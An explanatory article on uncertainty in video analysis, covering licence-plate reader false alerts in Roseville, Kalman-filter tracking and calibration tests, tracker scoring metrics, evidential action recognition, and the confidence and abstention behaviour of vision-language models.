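Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras that read each passing number plate and compare it with a list of wanted vehicles. The department reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles (71%) were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Davis Vanguard, a local news site that draws on reporting by Business Insider. Staff compare each alert with the photograph before acting, and the department says that no misread led to a stop or an arrest.

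Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. It attributes Roseville's results partly to how the city set up its cameras. The city photographs only the rear of vehicles, to avoid recording drivers' faces, and it used older cameras mounted higher and farther away than Flock recommends. Flock also says performance has improved greatly since then. Roseville has not confirmed this, because its data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong.

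The 96% and 71% figures are compatible, even before allowing for the set-up. A match requires every character to be correct, and a Californian car plate usually has seven. If errors are independent, the chance of reading all seven correctly is 0.96⁷, or about 75%. The true share could be higher because blur and dirt tend to spoil several characters on the same plate. It could reach 96% if the errors all fell on the same few plates.

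Matching against the list then selects for errors. When the camera reads an innocent car's plate correctly, nothing happens, as long as the list is right and the match has to be exact. An innocent car can set off an alert only through a misread, and nearly all passing cars are innocent. Suppose a million cars pass, ten of them wanted, and the camera reads 75% of plates correctly:

- It recognises 7.5 of the ten wanted cars on average.
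- It misreads about 250,000 innocent plates. If one misread in 14,000 happens to produce a plate on the list, this causes about 18 false alerts.

About 70% of the alerts are then false, even though the camera reads three-quarters of the plates correctly. If it read 95% correctly, the false share would drop to 27%. This share also depends on how many wanted cars pass and how long the list is, so nobody can work out from Roseville's 71% how often its cameras misread a plate.

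Repeated readings did not prevent false alerts either. The cameras misread the 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, and the false alerts continued after he removed a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause. After checking the first alert, police know that a different car with a nearly identical plate is driven locally, so the next alert is less likely to be real.

Some false alerts occur even when the system reads the plate correctly, so a perfectly calibrated score for the characters would not prevent them. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) describes a case in which the list contained "34 DTM" and the car's plate was "34 10 DTM". The system accepts partial matches because police sometimes have only part of a plate. In Los Angeles, police cameras made 210.5 million reads in two months of 2025. 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled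 over innocent people* reports that officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches but then found that the cars were not stolen. Sims reports in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* that outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions was a main cause.

Misreads also cause the system to miss wanted cars. If cameras read 75% of plates correctly, a system that requires an exact match misses one in four wanted cars at each camera. Roseville police recorded several cases in which the cameras failed to flag vehicles that officers were looking for. Abstaining on unclear plates would reduce false alerts but miss more wanted cars, unless someone checks the photographs the system sets aside.

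## Uncertainty in tracking objects

A number-plate reader can treat each photograph separately, but a tracker has to connect detections over time. There can be uncertainty about whether an object is there, where it is, and whether it is the same object as before. When the man in the street clip walks behind the van, all three become uncertain. He may have got into the van, he may be anywhere behind it, and the next person to come out may be someone else.

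Some trackers compute a probability that each object still exists. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for a man in a video, and the detector finds 70% of the people who are present in a frame. After one frame without a detection, the probability falls to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.73, and after two it is 0.45. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but if a van hides him for two seconds, the detector misses him in 50 consecutive frames at 25 frames per second. The probability would then fall almost to zero although he is still there.

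Many trackers instead use fixed rules to decide when to confirm or delete a track. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker for vehicles in drone videos that confirms a track after three consecutive matches and deletes it after 30 consecutive misses. The tracker gave one vehicle a new identity number when it reappeared after 50 frames out of sight.

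### One step of a Kalman filter

Most trackers estimate position with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting where an object will be and correcting the prediction with a measurement. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, give the general equations. For a single position along a pavement, they reduce to:

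predicted variance = old variance + motion variance

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + measurement variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

The motion variance allows for unexpected movement between measurements. Suppose the old variance is 0.8 square metres and the motion variance is 3.2, so the predicted variance is 4. The filter predicts that the man is at 20 metres, and a detection with a variance of 1 puts him at 22. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6 metres and the new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

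While the man is out of sight, the filter can only predict his position. If it predicts once per second, the variance after ten seconds without a detection is 0.8 + 10 × 3.2 = 32.8, which is a standard deviation of 5.7 metres. Most trackers also estimate speed, and an error in that estimate makes the uncertainty grow faster.

The new variance does not depend on what the detector measured. It would be 0.8 even if the detection had been 60 metres from the prediction, because the filter uses the noise figures it was given without checking them. An engineer therefore has to test those figures.

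### Testing the stated uncertainty

One test of the stated uncertainty uses the gap between measurement and prediction, called the innovation. Its variance is the predicted variance plus the measurement variance, here 4 + 1 = 5. If a detection is 6 metres from the prediction, the squared gap divided by this variance is 36/5 = 7.2. If the noise figures are correct and the errors are normally distributed, this ratio exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of steps and 7.2 in only 0.7%. The stated uncertainty may therefore be wrong, or the detection may belong to someone else.

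For a one-dimensional measurement, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is the squared difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by the variance the filter predicts for that difference. A single high value can occur by chance, so *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the NIS over a window of recent steps. This can be done while the tracker is in use because it doesn't require the objects' true positions. The average should be close to 1, and over 50 steps it should lie between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of windows.

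The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) tests the estimate itself:

NEES = (*x* − *x̂*)ᵀ P⁻¹ (*x* − *x̂*)

Here *x* is the true state, *x̂* is the estimate and P is its stated covariance. In one dimension, NEES is the squared error divided by the variance. If the man's true position is 23.6 metres, the estimate is 2 metres off and the NEES is 4/0.8 = 5. The average NEES should equal the number of quantities the filter estimates. A higher average means overconfidence and a lower one underconfidence. Because the calculation requires the true state, engineers can compute NEES only in simulation or with a separate, more accurate measuring system.

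The normalized innovation squared (NIS), which compares a filter's errors in predicting measurements with the covariance it states for them, can miss overconfidence in the filter's state estimates. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulated tracking a drone by radio. The normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which compares errors in the estimated state with their stated covariance, averaged 23.29 when it should have been 4, so the stated covariance was about six times too small. The NIS was below its expected value, which on its own would have suggested that the filter was too cautious.

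A tracking filter can have the correct average normalized innovation squared (NIS) even when its noise settings are wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated a moving particle with measurement noise of 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. A filter that assumed 0.12 and 0.29, along with the wrong motion noise, still had the correct average NIS. Its NIS values had the wrong spread, so the researchers recommend checking the spread as well.

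### Matching detections to tracks

A tracker has to choose which detection belongs to which track before it can correct a prediction. Many trackers first apply a gate, which rules out detections that are too far from the prediction given the uncertainty. Chou and colleagues compute the squared distance divided by the innovation variance and reject pairs above 5.99, the 95% limit in two dimensions. A detection 3 metres away passes if the variance is 5 in each direction (9/5 = 1.8) but fails if it is 1 (9/1 = 9).

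The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost, where the cost can combine distance, overlap and appearance. It does not measure how close the other matchings came to that cost. Suppose two people cross, with predicted positions of 0 and 1 metres and detections at 0.4 and 0.7 metres. Matching them in order gives squared distances that total 0.25, and swapping them gives 0.85. If both matchings were equally likely beforehand, the first has a probability of 95% when the innovation variance is 0.1 but only 51% when it is 5, and the algorithm picks it in both cases.

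Some tracking methods account for uncertainty about which detection belongs to which object. Joint probabilistic data association corrects each track with an average of the nearby detections, weighted by how likely each is to belong to it. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible matchings and drops the unlikely ones as later frames arrive. Both need more computation than committing to a single matching in each frame, since even five people and five detections can be matched one-to-one in 120 ways.

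### How trackers are scored

Researchers mostly use three measures to test trackers. Suppose a tracker draws a perfect box around a man in all 250 frames of a video but changes his ID number from 7 to 12 after the first 100 frames.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes | 99.6% |
| IDF1 | Pair each person with at most one track for the whole video, then take 2 × correctly numbered boxes / (true boxes + predicted boxes) | 60% |
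| HOTA | √(detection accuracy × association accuracy), averaged over several overlap thresholds | 72% |

MOTA subtracts only 1/250 for the single identity switch. IDF1 matches the man to track 12, which is correct in 150 frames, so the score is 300/500, or 0.6. HOTA combines detection accuracy, which is 1 here, with association accuracy. Association accuracy averages, over all correct boxes, the share of the man's path that each box's track covers. That share is 40% for the first 100 boxes and 60% for the other 150, so the average is 52%. False boxes on a track would lower it further. HOTA is the square root of the product of the two accuracies, which is √0.52, or about 0.72.

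Luiten and colleagues explain that all three measures take only boxes and identity numbers as input. A tracker that reports an error of 0.3 metres therefore scores the same as one that reports 5 metres, if their boxes and identity numbers are the same. Another measure, Track-mAP, ranks tracks by the confidence that each exists, but it ignores uncertainty about position and identity.

Xia, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA*, include the first two uncertainties. Their score is for trackers that give each object an existence probability *r* and a distribution of positions at every time step. It finds the pairing of tracks and true objects with the lowest total cost. These are the costs per time step with the settings in their simulation:

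| Cost | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position error of a matched object | *r* × *d*² | *r* = 0.8, *d* = 3: 7.2 |
| Wrong existence probability for a matched object | (1 − *r*) × 50 | *r* = 0.8: 10 |
| Missed object | 50 | 50 |
| False track | *r* × 50 | *r* = 0.1: 5 |
| Switch from one track to another | 4 | 4 |

The final score is the square root of the total. The squared distance *d*² is the squared error of the estimate plus its stated variances. For example, an estimate 2 metres off with a variance of 2.5 in each of two directions has a *d*² of 4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 9.

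In 100 simulated runs, six objects came close together and then separated. The new score mostly agreed with an older version that ignores uncertainty, but the two differed when objects were about to disappear. The older score requires a yes-or-no decision about each track, so it counted these objects as missed. The new score matched them to their tracks and penalized existence probabilities that were too low.

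However, a tracker can improve its score by understating its uncertainty. Stating a variance of zero always lowers *d*², and overstating the probability that an object exists can lower it too. Suppose 80 of 100 tracks follow real objects exactly and 20 follow nothing. If the tracker gives each the correct existence probability of 0.8, the average penalty is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16. If it gives each a probability of 1, the average is 0.2 × 50 = 10. Unlike the Brier score, this score is not a proper loss, so engineers still need a calibration test such as NEES alongside it.

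### Using uncertainty to match better

A tracker's stated uncertainty can help improve ordinary tracking scores, but using it as a strict gate to reject matches can lower them. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) compared several methods on 45 clips of basketball, football and volleyball, with identical detections. A tracker that enlarged all boxes by a fixed factor before measuring their overlap had a HOTA of 77.0. Adding a gate at the 95% limit lowered this to 71.3, and even the loosest gate tested lowered it by half a point. Athletes turn abruptly, so the motion model is often wrong, and a gate can only remove matches. Enlarging each box in proportion to its track's uncertainty, rather than by a fixed factor, raised HOTA to 78.0.

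Adari also postpones close decisions about identity. If swapping two players would barely change the matching score, the tracker later compares their appearance before and after the crossing, and can swap their identity numbers once. This raised HOTA by 1.0 on the test videos of both SportsMOT, a sports collection, and DanceTrack, a dance collection. On SportsMOT, identity switches rose from 1,238 to 1,414, because this measure penalizes corrections by counting each one as a switch for both players.

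The predicted position is no longer useful after a long gap in tracking. In the football clips, 64% of identity switches followed gaps of more than 20 frames, and in nearly all of these the player had left the picture, typically for 111 frames. When the software joined the resulting track fragments after the game, a gate based on predicted motion kept HOTA at 79.2, while matching by appearance alone raised it to 84.1. On the SportsMOT test videos, the full system scored 81.8 in August 2026, compared with 87.2 for a system that uses SAM 3 and needs much more computation.

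### Learned and hand-tuned uncertainty

A Kalman filter needs a measurement variance for every detection, and some trackers derive it from the detector's confidence. *Deep LG-Track* (Meng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a preset variance by 0.67 at a confidence of 0.9 and by 2.0 at 0.3. But a box can be badly placed even when the detector's class score is high. The same paper shows pedestrians with high class scores but separate localisation scores of 0.06 and 0.04. Partly hidden pedestrians can have well-placed boxes but low class scores.

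Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026), in *CalibTrack*, instead trained a small network to predict the covariance of each detection's position on the ground. It uses ten features, including distance, box size, confidence and the disagreement between different estimates of distance. The training combines the Gaussian loss described earlier with penalties for a wrong average NEES and wrong coverage. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

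- a hand-tuned rule from their earlier system, *ModTrack* (2026), in which the variance grows with distance and with disagreement between the distance estimates
- the hand-tuned covariance divided by the detector's confidence
- the hand-tuned covariance multiplied by one constant, fitted on held-out data

The experiments used two collections of 400 frames each. WildTrack has seven real cameras over an outdoor area of 12 by 36 metres, with about 20 pedestrians per frame. MultiviewX has six simulated cameras over a slightly smaller area, with about 40 pedestrians per frame. The experiments also simulated six bad conditions on both collections. Rain, snow, fog and dust came from an image generator, and the other two were random pixel noise and a brown tint.

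Each covariance went into three trackers. GM-PHD estimates how many people to expect at each place, JIPDA averages over possible matchings and computes existence probabilities, and a pruned δ-GLMB keeps several weighted matchings open. Only the covariance differed between runs of the same tracker. These are the IDF1 scores with GM-PHD:

| Covariance | WildTrack, clean | WildTrack, bad conditions | MultiviewX, clean | MultiviewX, bad conditions |
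|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 95.5 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 56.8 |
| Divided by confidence | 84.4 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| Multiplied by a constant | 91.2 | 73.2 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| Learned | 89.6 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 56.4 |

Hand tuning worked best on clean WildTrack images with all three trackers. On WildTrack images in bad conditions, learning had the highest average IDF1 with all three. With JIPDA it scored 75.5, against 72.1 for hand tuning, and with δ-GLMB it scored 67.6, against 65.4. However, hand tuning had a higher MOTA with δ-GLMB, 57.6 against 51.5. On MultiviewX the differences were small and inconsistent. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the denser crowd, because a covariance can't recover missed people or fully separate people who are close together.

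Hand tuning's lead on clean images is uncertain, partly because the scores come from only the last 40 frames, or 20 seconds of video. In a second experiment, the researchers divided each collection into five periods and tested on each in turn. Averaged over the three trackers, hand tuning's lead in MOTA on clean WildTrack images shrank from 3.1 points to 0.4. Learning kept its advantage in bad conditions, at 2.6 points of IDF1.

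The bad-weather result is limited because the researchers retrained the detector for each condition, so the experiment does not show how a system performs in fog its detector was not trained on. When they trained the covariance network without the condition used in the test, hand tuning had the better average MOTA in bad conditions on WildTrack.

Better-calibrated covariances did not always give better tracking. NEES divided by the number of dimensions is ideally 1. On clean WildTrack images, the learned covariances had a value of 1.13 and the hand-tuned ones, which were too large, had 0.45, but hand tuning tracked better. In bad conditions, the hand-tuned value was closer to 1 (0.86 against 1.58), but the learned covariances gave a higher IDF1. Training with the Gaussian loss alone brought NEES closer to 1 than the full training did, but IDF1 with GM-PHD was lower (76.2 against 77.8).

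One reason may be that errors cancel in an average. When the researchers fitted a separate constant to each bad condition, the covariances were still too small for the least confident detections and too large for the most confident ones. The learned covariances showed less of this variation with confidence. Another reason may be that a tracker can benefit from covariances that are somewhat too large, because they widen the gate and keep true matches that a strict gate would remove.

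The learned network still works when cameras fail, because it treats each detection separately. The tracker, however, has fewer detections to combine. These are IDF1 scores for the learned covariance with GM-PHD, averaged over every choice of missing cameras:

| Cameras removed | WildTrack, clean | WildTrack, bad conditions | MultiviewX, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| 1 | 88.3 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
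| 2 | 84.0 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 74.7 | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 17.3 | – |

Losing one of seven overlapping cameras barely changes the tracking score in clear conditions, but lowers it by almost five points in bad conditions, because fewer of the remaining cameras have a clear view of each person.

### Joining sightings across cameras

The cameras in these collections overlap, but those in most buildings leave gaps. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital in which one camera records someone entering the pharmacy at 8:14 and another records a nurse crossing the lobby at 8:20. The corridor between the pharmacy and the lobby has no camera. If the software gives both people the same number, the screen shows the nurse walking from one to the other, even though no camera recorded that walk.

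Such links are harder to get right when people look alike. Suppose the person from the pharmacy is one of ten people in similar uniforms who cross the lobby. The software correctly matches that person 90% of the time and wrongly matches each of the others 10% of the time. On average it finds 0.9 correct matches and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 false ones, so only half of its matches are right.

Errors also add up along a route. If each of a route's ten links is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per link, this rises to about 90%. If the errors are not independent, the figure for 95% links could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur on the same route, to 95%, if they always occur together. Single-camera tests do not measure this risk. MOTChallenge, for example, assigns a new identity number to someone who leaves the view and returns.

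A single continuous line on a map hides these gaps. Eurasia Review recommends that a system be able to show the last verified sighting, the first new sighting and the missing interval, and leave an uncertain link open. For the hospital, with the invented match rates above, the record could look like this:

| Time | Place | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 | Pharmacy | Video of a person entering |
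| 8:14–8:20 | Corridor | No video; 50% probability that both sightings show the same person |
| 8:20 | Lobby | Video of a nurse crossing |

The system would also need to keep the other candidates for each link, so that a reviewer who rejects a link can see who else might fit. For a longer route, it should show the probability that the whole route is correct and whether that figure assumes independent errors.

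### Forecasts from imperfect tracks

A vehicle or robot may use a track to predict where a pedestrian will go next. Researchers usually train forecasting models on paths labelled by hand, which lack a tracker's jitter and mismatches. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, gave three such models real tracker output from a street camera in Oxford. The models' predicted regions, meant to contain the pedestrian's future position 95% of the time, did so only 25.6%, 75.0% and 83.3% of the time.

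Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter made the forecasts more accurate but did not fix the coverage. For the best-covered model, the average area of the region shrank from 10.8 to 4.7 square metres and coverage fell from 83.3% to 75.1%, so the smoothed path looked more reliable than it was.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues pass the tracker's uncertainty to the forecasting model. For each past position, they weight several detections that might belong to the pedestrian by how well they match. The total variance is the detections' average variance plus the variance between their positions, as in Kendall and Gal's formula for dropout.

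If two equally weighted candidates are at 10 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 1, the average position is 12 metres and the total variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the distance between the candidates. An ordinary tracker would pick one candidate and report a variance of about 1. The weights are not calibrated probabilities, and the position variance comes from a rough formula based on box size and confidence.

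The researchers also trained the models on paths with artificial errors that persist from one frame to the next, as a tracker's errors do. They used the forecasts of a model trained on clean paths as a guide. Coverage on the Oxford videos rose to 86.2%, 95.0% and 97.5%. The regions from the model that had started at 83.3% also shrank, to 8.8 square metres.

The method does not handle completed identity switches. If track 7 has switched from the man to the woman behind the van, the forecasting model receives the first half of his path and the second half of hers. Once she is the only candidate nearby, the variance between candidates is zero, and nothing in the input marks where his path ends and hers begins.

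## Uncertainty in recognising actions and events

Even if a tracker follows the man in the street clip perfectly, the system still has to work out from his movements whether he fell, sat down or bent to tie a shoelace. Some frames look the same in all three cases.

### Why actions are harder than objects

A fall has no exact first frame, so two people may disagree about its timing even though they would draw the edges of a van in nearly the same place. Suppose one annotator marks the fall from 7.0 to 8.5 seconds, starting when the man stumbles, and another marks it from 7.3 to 9.0, ending when he lies still. The two intervals share 1.2 of the 2.0 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. If a test required an overlap of 0.75 with the second annotator, a system that matched the first exactly would fail.

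Several actions can also happen at once. A police officer may run, shout and draw a weapon in the same second. Softmax scores add up to 1, so three equally clear actions would get 0.33 each, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove all of them. A separate yes-or-no score for each action avoids this.

People also disagree about which action they are watching, and the final labels can hide this. *EV9V* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of heart-ultrasound videos that several doctors labelled independently. Senior colleagues settled the disputes, which left one label per video. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) labelled police body-camera recordings more quickly by having two AI models propose events and two people correct them. Mustafa and Husain did not measure how often the two people agreed, and they warn that annotators who start from a model's proposals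 may overlook events the model missed. Without a figure for human agreement, nobody can tell how much of a system's measured error comes from events that people would also label differently. Researchers could get this figure by collecting several independent labels per clip, as with the ten votes on each face in the emotion study described earlier.

### Right answers from the wrong evidence

An action recogniser can often get the right answer from the background alone. If nearly every training clip with a pool shows swimming, the network can learn that a pool implies swimming and may then give "swimming" a high score when the person in the water is drowning.

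Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, measured this effect with ten actions from Kinetics, a standard collection of video clips. Their network correctly identified the action in 91% of new Kinetics clips, but in 27% of clips from Mimetics, where people mime the same actions in unusual surroundings, such as surfing indoors. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

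Background bias also makes unknown actions harder to reject, because a new action often takes place in a familiar setting. In another test by Bao and colleagues, the unknown action that the network most often mistook for a known one was shooting a ball. It usually labelled these clips "archery", which Bao and colleagues attribute to the large areas of grass in videos of both actions.

### Counting the evidence for each action

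Bao and colleagues designed their method, DEAR, to reject unknown actions. It uses an evidential network, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. For each of *K* known actions, the network computes an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, which is zero or more. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic:

strength of class *k*: *α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1

total strength: *S* = *α*₁ + … + *α*_K

probability of class *k* = *α*ₖ / *S*

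uncertainty: *u* = *K* / *S*

With no evidence at all, every class has a strength of 1 and *u* is 1. More evidence for any class lowers *u*. Here are three invented clips for a network that knows only walking, sitting down and falling:

| Clip | Evidence (walk, sit, fall) | *S* | Probabilities | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fall | 0, 1, 14 | 18 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Fall that looks like sitting down | 0, 40, 40 | 83 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.04 |
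| Cartwheel, absent from training | 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 |

The top probability is below 0.5 for the second and third clips, so a threshold of 0.5 on that score would reject both. A threshold of 0.5 on *u* would reject only the cartwheel. However, *u* is lowest for the second clip, where the network cannot distinguish a fall from sitting down. A fall alarm would therefore need to check the probabilities as well as *u*.

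The basic training loss is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the true action. Since every class starts with a strength of 1, the network can reach a high probability only by producing a lot of evidence. Bao and colleagues add a penalty for right answers with high uncertainty and for wrong answers with low uncertainty. The penalty on confident mistakes has more weight early in training, when most answers are wrong, and the penalty on uncertain right answers has more weight later.

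### Countering the background

To reduce background bias, DEAR trains two extra branches that are designed to be poor at using motion. One receives the video's features in shuffled order, and the other uses two-dimensional filters, which do not combine information across frames. Both learn to recognise actions mainly from what a single frame shows, such as water or grass.

The main branch has to recognise the action while keeping its features statistically independent of those in the two biased branches. Training penalises the main branch for any dependence, using a measure that is zero only when two sets of features are independent. The biased branches are trained to stay similar to the main branch, so the main branch has to keep moving away from them. The biased branches are removed after training, so they don't slow the finished system.

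This step raised accuracy on the mimed actions from 27% to 34% and left accuracy on Kinetics at 91%. The network still got about two-thirds of the mimed clips wrong, so the step reduced its dependence on the background only slightly.

### How well DEAR rejected unknown actions

For the main tests, Bao and colleagues trained four networks on the 101 actions in the UCF-101 collection, then mixed in clips from two other collections as unknown actions. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating known clips from unknown ones taken from HMDB-51, a collection of 51 actions. Chance is 50%.

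| Network | Dropout | Softmax score | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 75.1% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| TSM | 73.9% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| SlowFast | 75.4% | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| TPN | 74.1% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

DEAR performed best with all four networks, but its lead over the plain softmax score was under 1.5 percentage points with three of them. Most of the improvement came from the debiasing step. With TPN, the extra penalty on uncertainty added 0.4 points and debiasing added another 1.7. A few of the "unknown" actions also occur in UCF-101, and Bao and colleagues did not remove them, which probably lowered every method's result.

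DEAR's probabilities remained badly calibrated when unknown actions were present. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029 on known actions alone, but 0.268 when the researchers included unknown actions as an extra class. The penalty designed to improve calibration had reduced this second error only slightly, from 0.284 to 0.268.

DEAR gives one answer per clip, which doesn't suit a scene where one person falls while two others run to help. An evidential network can handle such a scene by treating each combination of person and action as a separate yes-or-no question. With only two classes, "yes" and "no", the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution. If the network finds 8 units of evidence that a man is falling and none against, the probability is 9/10 and *u* is 2/10. It can also find 6 units of evidence that he is shouting without lowering the probability that he is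 falling. A tracking error would still assign the evidence to the wrong person.

### Evidential scores can be too low

Gou and colleagues tested the calibration of an evidential network that recognises which of nine standard views of the heart an ultrasound video shows. Although this is not action recognition, the heart's motion helps to distinguish views that look alike in a single frame. The network was right on 94.0% of 888 test videos, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen view was only 89.9%. Two conventional video networks of similar accuracy were slightly overconfident, with average probabilities of 94.9% and 96.6%.

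Gou and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the strength that every class has before the network counts any evidence. Their network uses 0.8 per class instead of 1, which adds up to 7.2 for nine classes. If a video yields 60 units of evidence, all for the right view, the probability of that view is still only (60 + 0.8) / (60 + 7.2) = 0.90.

Temperature scaling, with a temperature of 0.72, raised the scores and lowered the evidential network's ECE from 0.042 to 0.026. The two conventional networks ended at 0.026 and 0.016, so the evidential network had no advantage in calibration. All the videos came from one hospital, which had excluded poor recordings, and every video showed one of the nine views. The result therefore doesn't show how the scores behave on unfamiliar input, where DEAR's calibration was much worse.

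The network's uncertainty was more useful for locating a problem within a video. In one example, it peaked when the view was changing and the anatomy was unclear. At that moment, in all 18 training runs, the network favoured the same wrong view that it gave for the whole video. A doctor could use such a peak to decide which seconds to check, though Gou and colleagues have not tested whether this improves examinations.

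### Setting a threshold for answers about video

Vision-language models can answer questions about actions without a fixed list of classes. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether their stated confidence can be used to decide which answers to accept. The study gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since superseded, 300 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The questions were divided equally between what a video shows, the order of events, and why or how something happened. The model received 15 to 18 frames from each video and gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

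With no threshold, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. A threshold of 0.71 cut the error rate to 9.4%, but the answer rate dropped to 63.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.83 changed almost nothing, because the model mostly wrote round confidence scores such as 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.92, the answer rate dropped to 17.3%, with one error in 52 answers. An operator who wanted the model to answer 40% of the questions would have had no suitable threshold.

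Ortiz then removed two-thirds of the frames, leaving six per video, but the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes from this that the model does not "know when it does not know".

However, confidence should fall in line with accuracy, and losing two-thirds of the frames need not make two-thirds of the answers wrong. Many questions can be answered from a few frames. Ortiz's own results allow a better test, because they include accuracy and average confidence for each set of frames. They also include a separate run in which the model answered with a single letter and Ortiz took the confidence from its token probabilities:

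| Frames shown | Accuracy, stated-confidence run | Average stated confidence | Accuracy, token-probability run | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole video | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 |

With six frames from the whole video, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and stated confidence by 3.2, so the model remained about as overconfident as before. The 0.71 threshold also still worked, with an error of 9.3% among accepted answers, and the answer rate fell to 53.7%. In the token-probability run, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, so there was little reason for confidence to change.

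The two half-video conditions are a stronger test because each removes everything that happened in the other half. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points with only the first half and 3.7 with only the second, but average token probability fell by 1.0 point and rose by 0.1, respectively. Measured by token probability, the model's overconfidence nearly doubled, from about 5 points to almost 9. Stated confidence still fell roughly in line with accuracy, and errors above the threshold stayed at 8.9% and 10.3%.

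Ortiz's conclusion therefore holds better for token probabilities than for stated confidence. Even for token probabilities the evidence is limited, since a drop of 5.1 points is about 15 questions. The averages also don't show whether confidence fell for the questions whose answers were in the missing half.

The steady error rate of about 9% also hid differences between types of question. With six frames from the whole video, the model's confidence passed the threshold on 40 questions about the order of events instead of 53, and its errors fell from nine to three. On questions about what the video shows, its confidence passed the threshold 81 times with either number of frames, but its errors rose from six to 11. These numbers are small, but they show how a threshold can keep the same overall error rate while becoming less reliable for one type of question. Ortiz recommends monitoring the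 number of frames and the stretch of time they cover, instead of relying on confidence to reveal missing footage.

### Models that answer when they should abstain

A system can also let the model decide when to abstain. In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) tested whether nine families of vision-language models do this sensibly. The models were given a long stream of text or video and then judged whether a particular sequence or event had appeared in it. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points and abstaining scored 0. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when *λ* is 1, and more than 90% when *λ* is 9.

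Raising the penalty had little effect on how often the models answered. An operator therefore can't rely on warning the model about serious mistakes in the prompt, and would do better to set a threshold outside the model, as Ortiz did. The main test covered only models whose computation the researchers could calculate, which excluded closed models, but a simpler test of those gave similar results.

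Small open models can also fail to use the most important part of a question. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about the order in which a named character changes outfits in a television episode. The two best models correctly answered 37% and 38% of the 129 questions about *The Big Bang Theory*, where guessing would give 20%.

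The researchers then changed the character's name in the question but kept the same video and answer options. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so most answers should have changed. On *The Big Bang Theory*, the three models changed their answers in only 14%, 27% and 31% of cases. They did so more often when the new name belonged to a character of a different gender, which suggests that they used a rough cue instead of identifying the person. As with the pool and the swimmer, the models got some answers right without using the relevant evidence.

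Al-Ratrout and colleagues also added the option "I cannot determine this from the video", but the small models rarely chose it. These models received only 16 frames per episode, about one every 73 seconds, so they had some reason to abstain. Choosing frames from the scenes with outfit changes did not improve accuracy on *The Big Bang Theory*, so the missing frames were not the main problem there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which processed the whole video, was right 61% of the time. The researchers ran only some of the tests on it, so the abstention results apply only to the small models.

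### When several models agree on a wrong answer

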